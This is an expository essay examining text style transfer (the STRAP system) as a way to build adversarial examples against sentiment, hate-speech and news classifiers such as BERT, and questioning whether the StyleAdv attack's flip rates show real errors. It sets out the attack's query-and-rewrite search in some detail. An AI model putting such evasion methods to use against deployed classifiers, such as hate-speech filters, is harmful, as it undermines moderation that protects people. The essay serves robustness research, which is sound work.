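# Text style transfer as a source of adversarial examples for classifiers

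## The case for attacking classifiers through style

A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels "This is an infuriating film" as negative. When the sentence is rewritten in the style of the Bible as "How dreadful this movie is", the classifier labels it as positive. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this pair in *Mind the Style of Text!* to illustrate an attack based on text style transfer, which automatically rewrites a text in a chosen style while trying to preserve its meaning. Style here means patterns of word choice and sentence structure. Their attack changed over 90% of the film-review predictions it targeted in each of three language models, and they concluded that the models handle style badly. That conclusion depends on assumptions about the rewritten sentences as much as on the models' behaviour.

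### Classifiers, true labels and adversarial examples

A text classifier F assigns each text x to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on texts whose classes they know, then count how often it is right on texts held back from training. It is right about x when F(x) = y, where y is the true label of x. The true label is the class that competent human judges would give the text or, in some tasks, a recorded fact about it, such as the newspaper section it ran in.

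An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier now gets wrong although the right answer has stayed the same. Qi and colleagues start from a text x with F(x) = y and require two things of the altered text x':

1. The true label of x' is still y.
2. F(x') ≠ y.

Running the classifier shows whether its prediction changed. Checking that the true label stayed the same is harder, since a program that could determine the true label of any sentence would already be a perfect classifier. The definition still needs this requirement, because without it an attacker could replace a hostile review with a glowing one and count the changed prediction as a success. A similar problem occurs in practice. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes a sentence generator that tended to produce text of the opposite sentiment, as scored by a separate classifier.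 To reduce this, when turning negative predictions positive, the generator had to produce sentences that the separate classifier would score as, for example, 60% positive instead of 100%.

Some definitions are slightly different. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, counts an altered sentence as adversarial if it keeps the original *meaning* and the model misclassifies it. Sentences with the same meaning usually have the same label, but the case for style attacks depends on the assumption that preserving the meaning also preserves the label.

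### Why text lacks a safe distance

Research on adversarial images can preserve the correct label by keeping changes too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel moves by more than a tiny ε (‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε), a viewer sees the same picture and the correct label should stay the same. The classifier can still change its answer, because small changes add up. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified a photograph.

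*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that all changes to text are perceptible, unlike small changes to an image's pixels. The nearest substitute for a pixel limit is a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which the texts within r edits of x form a ball, B_r(x) = {x' : dist(x → x') ≤ r}, and a classifier is provably robust at x if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. Such proofs cover only small balls. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies correct answers for 38.80% of news items against any single-character edit, and for 13.93% against any two. Restyling a sentence takes far more edits than that.

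Edit distance is also an unreliable measure of whether the label has changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) change the meaning of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" by replacing one word, "summer's", with "winter's". The biblical version of the film review takes five word edits, as many as the sentence has words, but still reads as a complaint.

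Small changes to an image can also change its true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes the true label as the output of an oracle, which assigns each input a class, or "garbage" if no class fits. Limiting the size of a change therefore assumes that the oracle's label stays the same within that limit. This assumption can fail for handwritten digits, where altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One model was proven to classify 87% of test images correctly and to keep those predictions under any change up to ε = 0.4. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because people now saw a different digit while the model's prediction stayed the same.

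Designing a better distance measure is not an easy solution. If a distance always put texts with the same true label closer together than texts with different labels, anyone could classify a new text perfectly by taking one labelled example of each class and picking the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, and their reasoning applies to text as well as images.

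Someone attacking a text classifier therefore needs some other reason to believe that the altered text keeps its label. Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint on the altered text: it should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original, and not look tampered with. Which ones apply depends on the attack, but the first is the main safeguard for the label. Their own tests suggest that attackers often apply it loosely. They asked people whether the edits of two synonym-swapping attacks preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below their proposed pass mark of 4. When they tightened the constraints on one of the attacks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

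Paraphrasing seems better than limiting the number of edits for ensuring that an adversarial example keeps the original meaning, since a true paraphrase preserves meaning however many words it replaces. Style transfer is therefore attractive for attacking classifiers, provided that it really does paraphrase.

### Style transfer and attribute transfer

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) introduced STRAP, the rewriting system used in the 2021 attack, in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. They insist that style transfer must preserve meaning. They define style, loosely by their own account, as patterns of word choice and sentence structure that are distinct from a sentence's content and vary among "quasi-paraphrases", sentences with approximately the same meaning. They contrast style transfer with attribute transfer, which changes a property such as sentiment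 by altering the words that carry it. Rewriting "the film is dull" as "the film is gripping" is attribute transfer, while putting it into Elizabethan English is style transfer if the film stays dull.

Earlier style transfer systems often changed meaning along with style. Krishna and colleagues had people judge the output of two leading systems on making text more or less formal, a task that should preserve meaning, and fewer than 25% of the rewrites passed as paraphrases. They excluded sentiment, gender and political slant from their own evaluation because changing those attributes also changes meaning.

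Others in the field use "style" more loosely. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) lists sentiment as a style alongside politeness and formality. An earlier survey, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), says researchers tend to treat whatever attribute their corpora label as a style, though it acknowledges that sentiment is an arguable case. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) uses "style" and "attribute" interchangeably but notes that "attribute" includes changes of meaning that a linguist would not call style. The distinction is decisive for an attack on a sentiment classifier, because a system that transfers sentiment changes the true label on purpose, and a classifier that changes its answer to match is correct.

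### Three tasks

Qi and colleagues tried their attack on three datasets, and the grounds of the true label differ from one to the next.

SST-2 is the two-class version of a dataset of film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) split the sentences into phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a 25-point slider from very negative to very positive. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence them. The label therefore records how a sentence strikes someone who reads it on its own. The older collection from which the dataset was built labelled each sentence by the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, but Socher and colleagues noticed that many sentences could pass for neutral when read alone. SST-2 leaves out the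 neutral sentences.

HS, for hate speech, consists of sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), de Gibert, Perez and colleagues count a sentence as hateful only if it is a deliberate attack on a specific group of people, motivated by aspects of that group's identity. An offensive word alone is not enough. Three annotators agreed on about 91% of sentences, though agreement corrected for chance was more modest (a kappa of roughly 0.6, where 1 is perfect). For 22.7% of the hateful sentences, the annotators asked to see earlier posts before deciding, so a label in HS can depend on context that the classifier does not receive.

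In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built AG's News from the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest categories of an existing web news corpus. They used no raters, because each article's label is the category it already had. Since the label records the article's origin, rewording the article can't change it, though it could leave a reader unable to tell what the label was.

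| Dataset | Classes | Average length | Test texts | Accuracy of the three attacked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive, negative | 19.3 words | 1,821 | 88.1–91.7% |
| HS | Hateful, clean | 19.2 words | 1,999 | 90.6–92.5% |
| AG's News | World, sports, business, science and technology | 37.8 words | 7,600 | 91.0–91.3% |

The accuracies that Qi and colleagues measured before any attack are similar, but they are not directly comparable because the datasets have different class balances. Clean sentences outnumber hateful ones in the published HS data by more than seven to one, so a program that always answered "clean" would score about 88%. On AG's News, which has four classes of equal size, a constant answer would score 25%.

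### The argument

Qi and colleagues do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but its parts are all in the paper. They define style as independent of meaning and infer that it is "task-irrelevant" for most language tasks. They say that STRAP does not change attributes such as sentiment. From the success of the attack they conclude that existing models "do not learn or cope with the feature of text style very well". Put in order:

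1. Style can change without any change in content.
2. The true label of a text depends on its content alone.
3. The rewriting system changes only style.
4. Therefore, when a rewrite flips a correct prediction, the classifier has made an error.

The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. If they hold, x' has the same content as x and therefore the same true label y, and any prediction other than y is wrong by definition.

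Premise 1, that style and content can be separated, would be false if every change of register also changed what a sentence says. Some linguists come close to this view. Krishna and colleagues cite Penelope Eckert, who regards style and meaning as inseparable, but they defend their own distinction between the two mainly on the grounds that it is useful.

Premise 2 is false for a task if two texts can have the same content but different true labels. Morris and colleagues give the uncontroversial example of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Such cases are less obvious for sentiment and hate speech. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic and hateful posts in formal, casual, inspirational or humorous styles preserved their meaning but shifted their emotion labels, often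 from negative towards neutral or positive. A result like that would count against the premise if readers of both versions agreed that the same content now had a different label.

Premise 3 is a claim about one piece of software, and rewrites that add, drop or distort content would refute it. Finding such rewrites takes human readers, and Qi and colleagues used them only for the film reviews. The usual automatic scores measure how similar a rewrite is to its source, and Pauli and colleagues object that these scores cannot distinguish a change of style from a mistake in content. On a test set of 500 samples that mixed bold restylings with deliberate content errors, many of the scores showed no correlation with human judgement. This is still a problem in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which calls for a better separation of changes in meaning from changes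 in style. It found that restyling claims left the accuracy of fact-checking models largely intact but shifted their probabilities in consistent ways under some conditions.

Even if we grant all three premises, the argument establishes only that the classifier erred. Qi and colleagues also attribute such errors to the models' poor grasp of style. But a classifier that has seen little biblical English might misclassify any equally unfamiliar wording. Ruling this out would require comparing restyled sentences with others that are just as unfamiliar.

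## How a sentence is rewritten in another style

Nobody has written thousands of film reviews in both modern and biblical English, so a program that turns one into the other has no ready-made matched examples to learn from. STRAP generates its own, but each step of that process can change the content as well as the style, so premise 3, that the rewriting system changes only style, may not hold.

### Removing style and putting it back

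Krishna and colleagues begin with a separate collection of sentences for each style, such as verses from the Bible. They build and use STRAP in three steps:

1. A paraphraser, f_para, rewrites each sentence x in different and plainer words: z = f_para(x). This gives pairs (z, x) that mean roughly the same, though only x is in the original style.
2. Another model, the inverse paraphraser f_inv, learns to turn each z back into its x. Training raises the probability that it assigns to each successive word of the original sentence. Every style has its own inverse paraphraser.
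3. To restyle a new sentence s, STRAP runs it through the paraphraser and then through the inverse paraphraser for the desired style: s' = f_inv(f_para(s)).

The input sentence can be in any style, because the paraphraser should reduce it to the kind of plain wording that the inverse paraphraser learned to rewrite. Both models are versions of GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

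One of the published examples starts with a line in Shakespeare's English, "Have you importuned him by any means?" The paraphraser turns it into "did you ever try to import him?" and the biblical inverse paraphraser turns that into "hast thou ever tried to import him?" The style has changed as intended, but "importune" means "pester", and the paraphraser lost that meaning when it replaced the word with "import". The inverse paraphraser can't correct such a mistake because it receives only the paraphrase z, not the original sentence.

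The training method also encourages the inverse paraphraser to invent details. If the paraphraser drops a detail from x, the target sentence still contains it, so the inverse paraphraser scores better if it adds something missing from its input. The best it can do is guess, based on what sentences in that style usually contain.

### Choosing the training pairs

The paraphraser also needed training pairs, which Krishna and colleagues took from ParaNMT-50M. This collection pairs English sentences with English machine translations of their Czech counterparts. Many of these translations are close to copies of the original sentences. A paraphraser trained on them would learn to copy and leave the original style in place, so the researchers filtered the collection heavily.

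| Pairs removed at each stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| None | 51.41 million |
| Low similarity of meaning | 30.49 million |
| Too many three-word sequences in common | 9.03 million |
| More than half the words in common | 1.96 million |
| Shared words in much the same order | 112,010 |
| Lengths more than five words apart | 82,640 |
| Not in English | 74,550 |

The check on meaning removed about 40% of the pairs. The next three filters, which all select for different wording, removed over 99% of the rest. It's unclear how strict the check on meaning was, because the paper gives the minimum similarity score as 0.7 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix.

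The filtering made the paraphraser better at removing style. A classifier choosing among eleven styles correctly identified 88.9% of original sentences but only 42.5% after paraphrasing. With a paraphraser trained without the filters for different wording, it identified 51.5%. The filtering also lowered similarity to the source, from 83.9 to 72.5 on an automatic scale with a maximum of 100. Some of that drop may come from the new wording rather than lost meaning, but it occurs before STRAP adds any new style.

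The paraphrasing step can change a sentence's meaning, but restyling works much less well without it. When Krishna and colleagues skipped this step on a task of making text more or less formal, the similarity score rose from 72.5 to 78.5, but the share of outputs that a classifier placed in the target style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

### Trading meaning for style

STRAP's user can also adjust how varied the output is. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and setting p = 0 corresponds to greedy decoding. If the top three candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, p = 0.6 allows only the first two, while p = 0.9 allows all three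 and at least one more.

Krishna and colleagues assembled a corpus of about 15 million sentences to measure the effect across eleven styles: Shakespeare, James Joyce, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics, transcribed phone conversations, two sets of tweets (one in African American English) and American prose from three periods. They rewrote 1,000 sentences from each style into each of the other ten and scored the results automatically.

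| Target style | p | Classified as target style | Similarity to source | Classified as grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0 | 40.1% | 67.4 | 78.4% |
| | 0.6 | 48.4% | 63.4 | 71.1% |
| | 0.9 | 55.7% | 56.5 | 56.2% |
| Bible | 0 | 48.0% | 58.4 | 81.2% |
| | 0.6 | 52.5% | 55.1 | 79.8% |
| | 0.9 | 56.9% | 49.4 | 74.0% |
| English tweets | 0 | 20.0% | 71.0 | 79.1% |
| | 0.6 | 28.9% | 67.5 | 72.2% |
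| | 0.9 | 40.8% | 60.0 | 55.5% |

As p rises, more of the output matches the target style, but less of it stays close to the source. The researchers considered p = 0.6 the best compromise for this corpus. At that setting, their headline style accuracy is 48.4%, meaning the style classifier recognised the intended style in about half the rewrites. It recognised 88% of genuine sentences, so most of the shortfall comes from STRAP. This makes it harder to attribute a targeted classifier's errors to style. If its prediction changes on a "tweet" that doesn't read like a tweet, the cause may be the paraphrasing.

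Biblical rewrites had the lowest similarity scores of all eleven styles at p = 0 and p = 0.6. Rewrites in the style of tweets were closer to their sources, but at p = 0 only a fifth of them passed as tweets.

### What the human raters accepted

Automatic scores are weak evidence of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, so Krishna and colleagues also hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each system, three people judged whether each of 150 rewritten sentences was a grammatical paraphrase of the original, an ungrammatical paraphrase, or not a paraphrase. The researchers used the majority answer and collected more ratings if all three people disagreed.

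With greedy decoding, 76.0% of the formality rewrites and 79.3% of the rewrites between Shakespearean and modern English passed as paraphrases, grammatical or not. At p = 0.9, the figures fell to 56.7% and 54.0%. These results are still far better than those of the two earlier systems, which did not exceed 38% even on Shakespeare. But a failure rate of about one in five with greedy decoding, and closer to one in two at p = 0.9, is high for anyone who needs every rewrite to keep its meaning.

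Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Krishna and colleagues automatically counted exact copies of the input as grammatical paraphrases. This was reasonable, since a copy would fail the separate test for style. The share of greedy outputs that passed both tests was 54.7% for formality and 56.0% for Shakespeare. Agreement between raters was also only slight to moderate (kappa between 0.13 and 0.45), and they seemed to find Shakespeare harder to judge than modern English. Nobody rated the rewrites into the other styles of the larger corpus, such as the Bible and tweets.

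The raters answered a question about paraphrase, so their answers don't show whether a sentence would keep its label in a classification task. A rewrite can be a bad paraphrase and still have the right label. For example, a hostile review that loses the lead actor's name is still hostile. A rater might also accept a rewrite that says approximately the same thing but is milder, which could change the label if the original review was only slightly negative. The 76% and 79% are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on how often labels survive. Measuring that would require raters to judge the label itself.

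### Which mistakes could change a label

Krishna and colleagues describe four common kinds of failure. The first is trouble with rare words, such as the misreading of "importuned". The second is the loss of a key word, as when the paraphraser drops "carbon" and turns a machine made of "little straws of carbon" into one made of straw. The third is invented detail. To fit Shakespeare's style, STRAP changes the location of a class from "Ray Hubbard" to "the house of the Dukedom". The fourth is a subtle shift in meaning, as when "Knoxville aint for me" becomes "I'm not in Knoxville" and finally "i don't know Knoxville".

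The harm from such mistakes depends on the task. The straw machine and the dukedom wouldn't affect a sentiment label, since neither original sentence expressed an opinion. The Knoxville sentence expressed mild dislike, but its rewrite states a fact, which most readers would probably call neutral. SST-2 has no neutral class, so a sentiment classifier would have to label the rewrite positive or negative, and neither label would clearly be an error.

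A news article keeps its topic label however it is reworded, but a rewrite that drops "carbon" from a science story or adds a duke to a business story makes that label harder for any reader to infer. If a paraphraser dropped the name of the group under attack from hate speech, it would remove the basis for the label. An invented detail could also create a basis for the label where there was none.

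Some of the outputs that Krishna and colleagues print as ordinary examples have the same problem. A tweet complaining "i wanted to sleep but now i cant" becomes "sleep is my preferred repose" in the style of Joyce, which loses the complaint. "I Use To Think They Were Ugly" becomes "I thought them odious—and hateful" in the prose of the 1810s. The original suggests that the writer has changed their mind, while the rewrite keeps only the insult and strengthens it. A rhetorical question implying that nobody ever found Gaston de Marignac objectionable becomes a question about when people discovered his "foul faults" in Shakespeare's style. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often such reversals happen. But they show that premise 3 does not hold for every rewrite, and that some of the exceptions change what a sentiment label records.

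### Why similarity scores miss these changes

An attacker could try to screen out bad rewrites with an automatic similarity score. Usually, a model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the two embeddings u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this in their survey as a standard test of whether style transfer has preserved content.

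A simplified case shows how cosine similarity between sentence embeddings can miss a change in meaning. Suppose that a sentence's embedding is the sum of its words' vectors, and that the vectors of different words are perpendicular and equal in length. If two sentences each have n different words and differ in only one of them, their cosine similarity is (n − 1)/n. For a film review of 19 words, about the average in SST-2, this is 18/19, or roughly 0.95. The score is the same whether "film" replaces "movie" or "delightful" replaces "dreadful". Adding "not" to the review gives √(19/20), or about 0.97, so the negated sentence scores higher than the one that only replaces "movie" with "film".

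Real embedding models are more sophisticated, but many have the same weakness. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine similarity, and that embedding models also tend to be insensitive to antonyms. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested models on a headline about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity. The models scored the headline's similarity to a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 out of 1, and to a negated version of the headline. A good model should score the paraphrase much higher, but most of those tested did not.

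Restyling adds the opposite problem, since a score may also fall when only the style has changed. One test item from Pauli and colleagues begins with the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". One rewrite changes most of the wording and has the "Great Presidents" of the two countries strengthening important ties over lunch. Another keeps most of the wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the Brazilian first lady. A score that rewards shared wording will tend to rate the second rewrite higher, even though it names the wrong person.

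Cosine similarity was among the scores that showed no correlation with human ratings on this test set (0.01), though its correlation had averaged 0.62 on the outputs of existing style transfer systems. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the earlier figure was misleadingly high because the successful rewrites in those datasets happened to stay close to their sources, so a measure of closeness also seemed to measure accuracy.

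This is a concern for STRAP because Krishna and colleagues used the same embedding-based similarity model to filter the training pairs and score the output. If the model gives a high score to a paraphrase that has lost a "not", the error can enter the training data and then go uncounted in the results. They chose the model for its strong performance on standard similarity benchmarks, but the polar bear headline comes from such a benchmark, so a model can do well on one and still make this mistake.

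Later systems still use similarity scores to measure how well a rewrite preserves meaning. Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, train a system partly to maximise cosine similarity and then evaluate it with the same similarity model, though they add human ratings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, compare the embeddings of forum posts before and after rewriting. They also check whether the rewritten posts still work for tasks such as predicting their subject. This check is closer to testing whether rewriting preserves the label, but it relies on a classifier, whose output can't be assumed correct when the rewrites are meant to fool classifiers.

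Asking a large language model to compare the two sentences seems to work better, though the results depend on the model. In tests by Pauli and colleagues, Llama 3 70B's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4 matched human judgements of content more closely than traditional measures did, while a Llama model tended to underperform.

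### Are large language models more faithful?

A chatbot can now be asked to rewrite a film review in biblical style, but early results with this approach were unimpressive. *STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) compared several systems on the eleven-style corpus, using a score out of 100 that combined style, grammar and similarity of meaning. STRAP scored 14.6. GPT-3, with over 200 times as many parameters, scored between 10.8 and 14.7, depending on how many examples its prompt contained. The paper's own system, which was about the size of STRAP's models but was trained with reinforcement learning on the combined score, reached 34.3. The combined score doesn't show which system was most faithful to the source.

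Some results from newer models look better, but on easier tasks. *PersonaFactory* (2026) used language models to rewrite people's chatbot prompts in the voices of invented users. Two of its authors annotated 100 rewrites and judged that 92 kept the core request. Under stricter labels, one of them marked 34 of the 100 as having drifted from the original. The rewriting model had also often added something, such as extra context or a requirement that the user had only implied. Such additions usually leave the core request intact, but an added phrase could easily carry sentiment.

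*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* used even lighter edits, with an instruction to keep the meaning. Four language-processing researchers judged 282 altered scientific claims and found 81.8% consistent with the original. The figure was 74.5% for claims that a model had polished to sound more convincing to reviewers, and 90.0% even when the only change was one added decorative word, such as "noteworthy". The judges broadly agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning, so part of the remaining 18% depends on how strictly such a change is defined.

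*HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding test, in which systems had to imitate a particular Reddit user from a handful of posts. Raters gave a score of 0 if less than half of the content survived, 1 if between half and three-quarters did, and 2 if more did. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, averaged 1.17. The much smaller systems built for the task averaged between 1.10 and 1.20, so GPT-5.4 had no clear advantage in preserving content.

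In that study, GPT-5.4 scored lower than two older OpenAI models on the automatic measure of how well meaning was preserved. On the Reddit posts, it scored 0.60, against 0.70 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.73 for GPT-5 mini. It also moved furthest from the original authors' styles. This looks like the trade-off that STRAP's users control with p, although the automatic measure may have penalised extensive rewording as well as lost content.

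Revising text without a target style can have a similar effect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and three language models revised the same essays. The models moved the text further from the first draft than people did, and in much the same direction across essays. But the comparison used embeddings, so some of that movement could reflect changes in style rather than meaning.

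The old kinds of mistake still occur. Shin and colleagues report that their system, a small trained model like STRAP, drops details when it imitates a terse writer and invents them when it imitates a chatty one. In one example, the original sentence said that the writer doesn't respect early season rankings at all. In the rewrite, the writer is merely "not a big fan" of them, is glad that someone is enjoying the game, and adds that AJ Green is a good player. A sentiment classifier that labeled the original negative and the rewrite positive would arguably be correct.

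None of these studies repeats STRAP's test with a current model, and their rating scales differ, so 92% or 82% can't be compared directly with STRAP's 76% and 79%. The higher figures come from tasks that require smaller changes. When asked to imitate someone else's style, GPT-5.4 preserved content about as well as much smaller systems did. Replacing STRAP with a large language model would probably avoid blunders like "import him", but on this evidence premise 3 still wouldn't be safe to assume, and someone would have to read the rewrites.

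## What the attack does and what its flip rate counts

StyleAdv, which Qi and colleagues built on STRAP, attacks a classifier by rewriting a sentence repeatedly, with no one reading the rewrites, until its prediction changes. The flip rate, which Qi and colleagues call the attack success rate, is the share of sentences for which the attack finds such a rewrite.

### The search

StyleAdv starts from a sentence x that the classifier F labels correctly, so F(x) = y.

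1. STRAP rewrites x in five styles: Shakespeare, English tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics.
2. The classifier labels each rewrite x'. A rewrite is a flip if F(x') ≠ y.
3. If there are several flips, StyleAdv compares their embeddings with that of x, using a model called Sentence-BERT, and keeps the closest.
4. If there are none, STRAP produces new rewrites from a different random seed. The attack fails if no rewrite has worked after 50 queries to the classifier.

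The attacker sees only the predicted labels. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) calls this a decision-based attack. In a score-based attack, the attacker also sees the probability that the classifier gives each class, and can therefore tell when a failed attempt came close and build on it. StyleAdv has no access to these probabilities, and each new batch of rewrites is independent of the ones that failed.

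Qi and colleagues set the limit of 50 because a real attacker could not query a classifier too often. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) explains that commercial services restrict the number of queries and charge for each one.

StyleAdv uses the similarity comparison in step 3 only to choose among rewrites that flip the prediction. It sets no minimum similarity, so if just one rewrite flips the prediction, it counts as a success however far its meaning has drifted from the original. The choice of similarity model therefore can't affect the flip rate. When Kassem and Saad (2024) re-ran the attack in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, they asked its inventors which model to use and were told that any would work.

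Kassem and Saad produced all 50 rewrites, ten per style, before choosing the flip closest to the original. The script released by THUNLP (2021), the inventors' research group, takes one style at a time, makes ten rewrites and stops at the first flip, without comparing similarity. Given the same 50 rewrites, all these versions would have the same flip rate, because one flip is enough to count. They would save different rewrites, so human raters would see different text.

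### One review in five styles

Qi and colleagues illustrate the attack with a review that recommends a film to anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and "hell houses", which are church-run attractions that dramatise sin and damnation. The classifier correctly labels the review positive.

| Version | Wording of the recommendation | What is left of "hell houses" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
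| Original | "it's an eye-opener" | "hell houses" | Positive |
| Shakespeare | "This is a great eye-opener for any that knows not" | "hell" | Positive |
| Tweets | "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea" | "hell" | Negative |
| Bible | "This is a great eye-opener to them that are unlearned" | Nothing | Positive |
| Poetry | "Great eye-opener for those who know not" | "hell" | Positive |
| Lyrics | "It's a great eye-opener for anyone who doesn't know" | "hell" | Positive |

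The tweet is the only flip, so it becomes the adversarial example. Qi and colleagues say it keeps the original's meaning and is quite fluent. Most readers would probably still take it as a recommendation, though a weaker one. The original asserts that the film is an eye-opener, while the tweet takes this for granted and says who the film is for.

It's harder to say that style caused the flip. None of the rewrites kept the word "houses", and the four that stayed positive all gained the word "great". The tweet is the only rewrite without "great". It also contains "no idea", which a sentiment classifier may classify as negative, and it has no slang, hashtag or abbreviation to mark it as a tweet. Any of these changes in wording may have caused the flip.

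### The definition

Let C be the set of test sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and let x'₁, …, x'₅₀ be the rewrites of a sentence x. Then:

flip rate = |{x ∈ C : F(x'ⱼ) ≠ y for at least one j ≤ 50}| / |C|

The flip rate's denominator includes only sentences that the classifier got right before the attack, since the released script skips the others. The flip rate therefore differs slightly from the error rate under attack. BERT, one of the three models that Qi and colleagues attacked, classified 91.71% of the SST-2 film reviews correctly, and the attack flipped 91.47% of those it targeted. If that rate holds for the whole test set, BERT's accuracy under attack is 91.71% × (1 − 0.9147), or about 7.8%.

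The flip rate counts a sentence as flipped as soon as one rewrite fools the classifier, even if the classifier would be right about the other 49. It therefore measures how often an attacker with 50 tries can find a rewrite that works, not how often the classifier is wrong about restyled sentences.

The formula also leaves out the true label of the rewrite, so a StyleAdv attack would count as a success even if STRAP had turned praise into criticism. Qi and colleagues define their success rate as the percentage of attacks that produce an adversarial example, but an automatic count can't establish that a rewrite is one. They checked labels separately, and only for film reviews. Human raters found that 49.5% of a sample of StyleAdv's successes had kept the original sentiment.

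### Flip rates and the two rival attacks

Qi and colleagues attacked BERT (110 million parameters), ALBERT (11 million) and DistilBERT (65 million). They compared StyleAdv with two earlier attacks that also rewrite whole sentences, and limited each attack to 50 queries.

One competing attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to represent sentences as vectors. The attack shifts a sentence's vector slightly and turns the result back into text. The other uses a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure.

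| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | StyleAdv | 91.47% | 95.51% | 96.21% |
| | SCPN | 52.84% | 59.98% | 64.73% |
| | GAN | 26.42% | 39.40% | 47.53% |
| HS (hate speech) | StyleAdv | 51.25% | 59.03% | 31.00% |
| | SCPN | 6.56% | 7.56% | 1.36% |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 58.36% | 80.70% | 89.54% |
| | SCPN | 32.98% | 30.91% | 51.04% |

Outside film reviews, StyleAdv's flip rates run from 31% to just under 90%. DistilBERT has the highest flip rate of the three models on film reviews and news but the lowest on hate speech, so these results don't show that any one model is generally the most vulnerable. Qi and colleagues report no GAN results for hate speech or news because they could not train a usable network on those datasets.

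StyleAdv beats SCPN in all nine comparisons, but this is not good evidence about style because the two attacks also use different paraphrasing models. SCPN has ten sentence templates, according to Kassem and Saad, while STRAP can keep sampling new wordings in five styles. StyleAdv might win because its attempts are more varied. Giving STRAP's plain paraphraser the same 50 tries without the restyling step would test the effect of style more directly, but Qi and colleagues did not report that comparison.

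SCPN's results also show how much flip rates depend on the experiment. Against BERT on AG's News, it flipped 32.98% of predictions in Qi and colleagues' tests but 63.4% in Moraffah and Liu's, which is higher than StyleAdv's 58.36% on the same task. Moraffah and Liu also reported a 70.2% flip rate for a GAN-based attack on this dataset. Comparing StyleAdv's figure from one paper with its rivals' figures from the other would make restyling look like the weakest of the three attacks.

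### What the quality scores measure

Qi and colleagues scored the adversarial examples automatically for fluency and grammar. Their measure of fluency was perplexity, which depends on how well a language model (here GPT-2) can predict each word from those before it. For a text of n words w₁, …, wₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. Lower scores suggest more natural text. The grammar score is the number of errors found by a program called LanguageTool. The results for film reviews strongly favoured StyleAdv.

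| Attack on SST-2 | Perplexity: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT | Grammar errors: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 228.7, 191.9, 180.7 | 1.15, 1.16, 1.13 |
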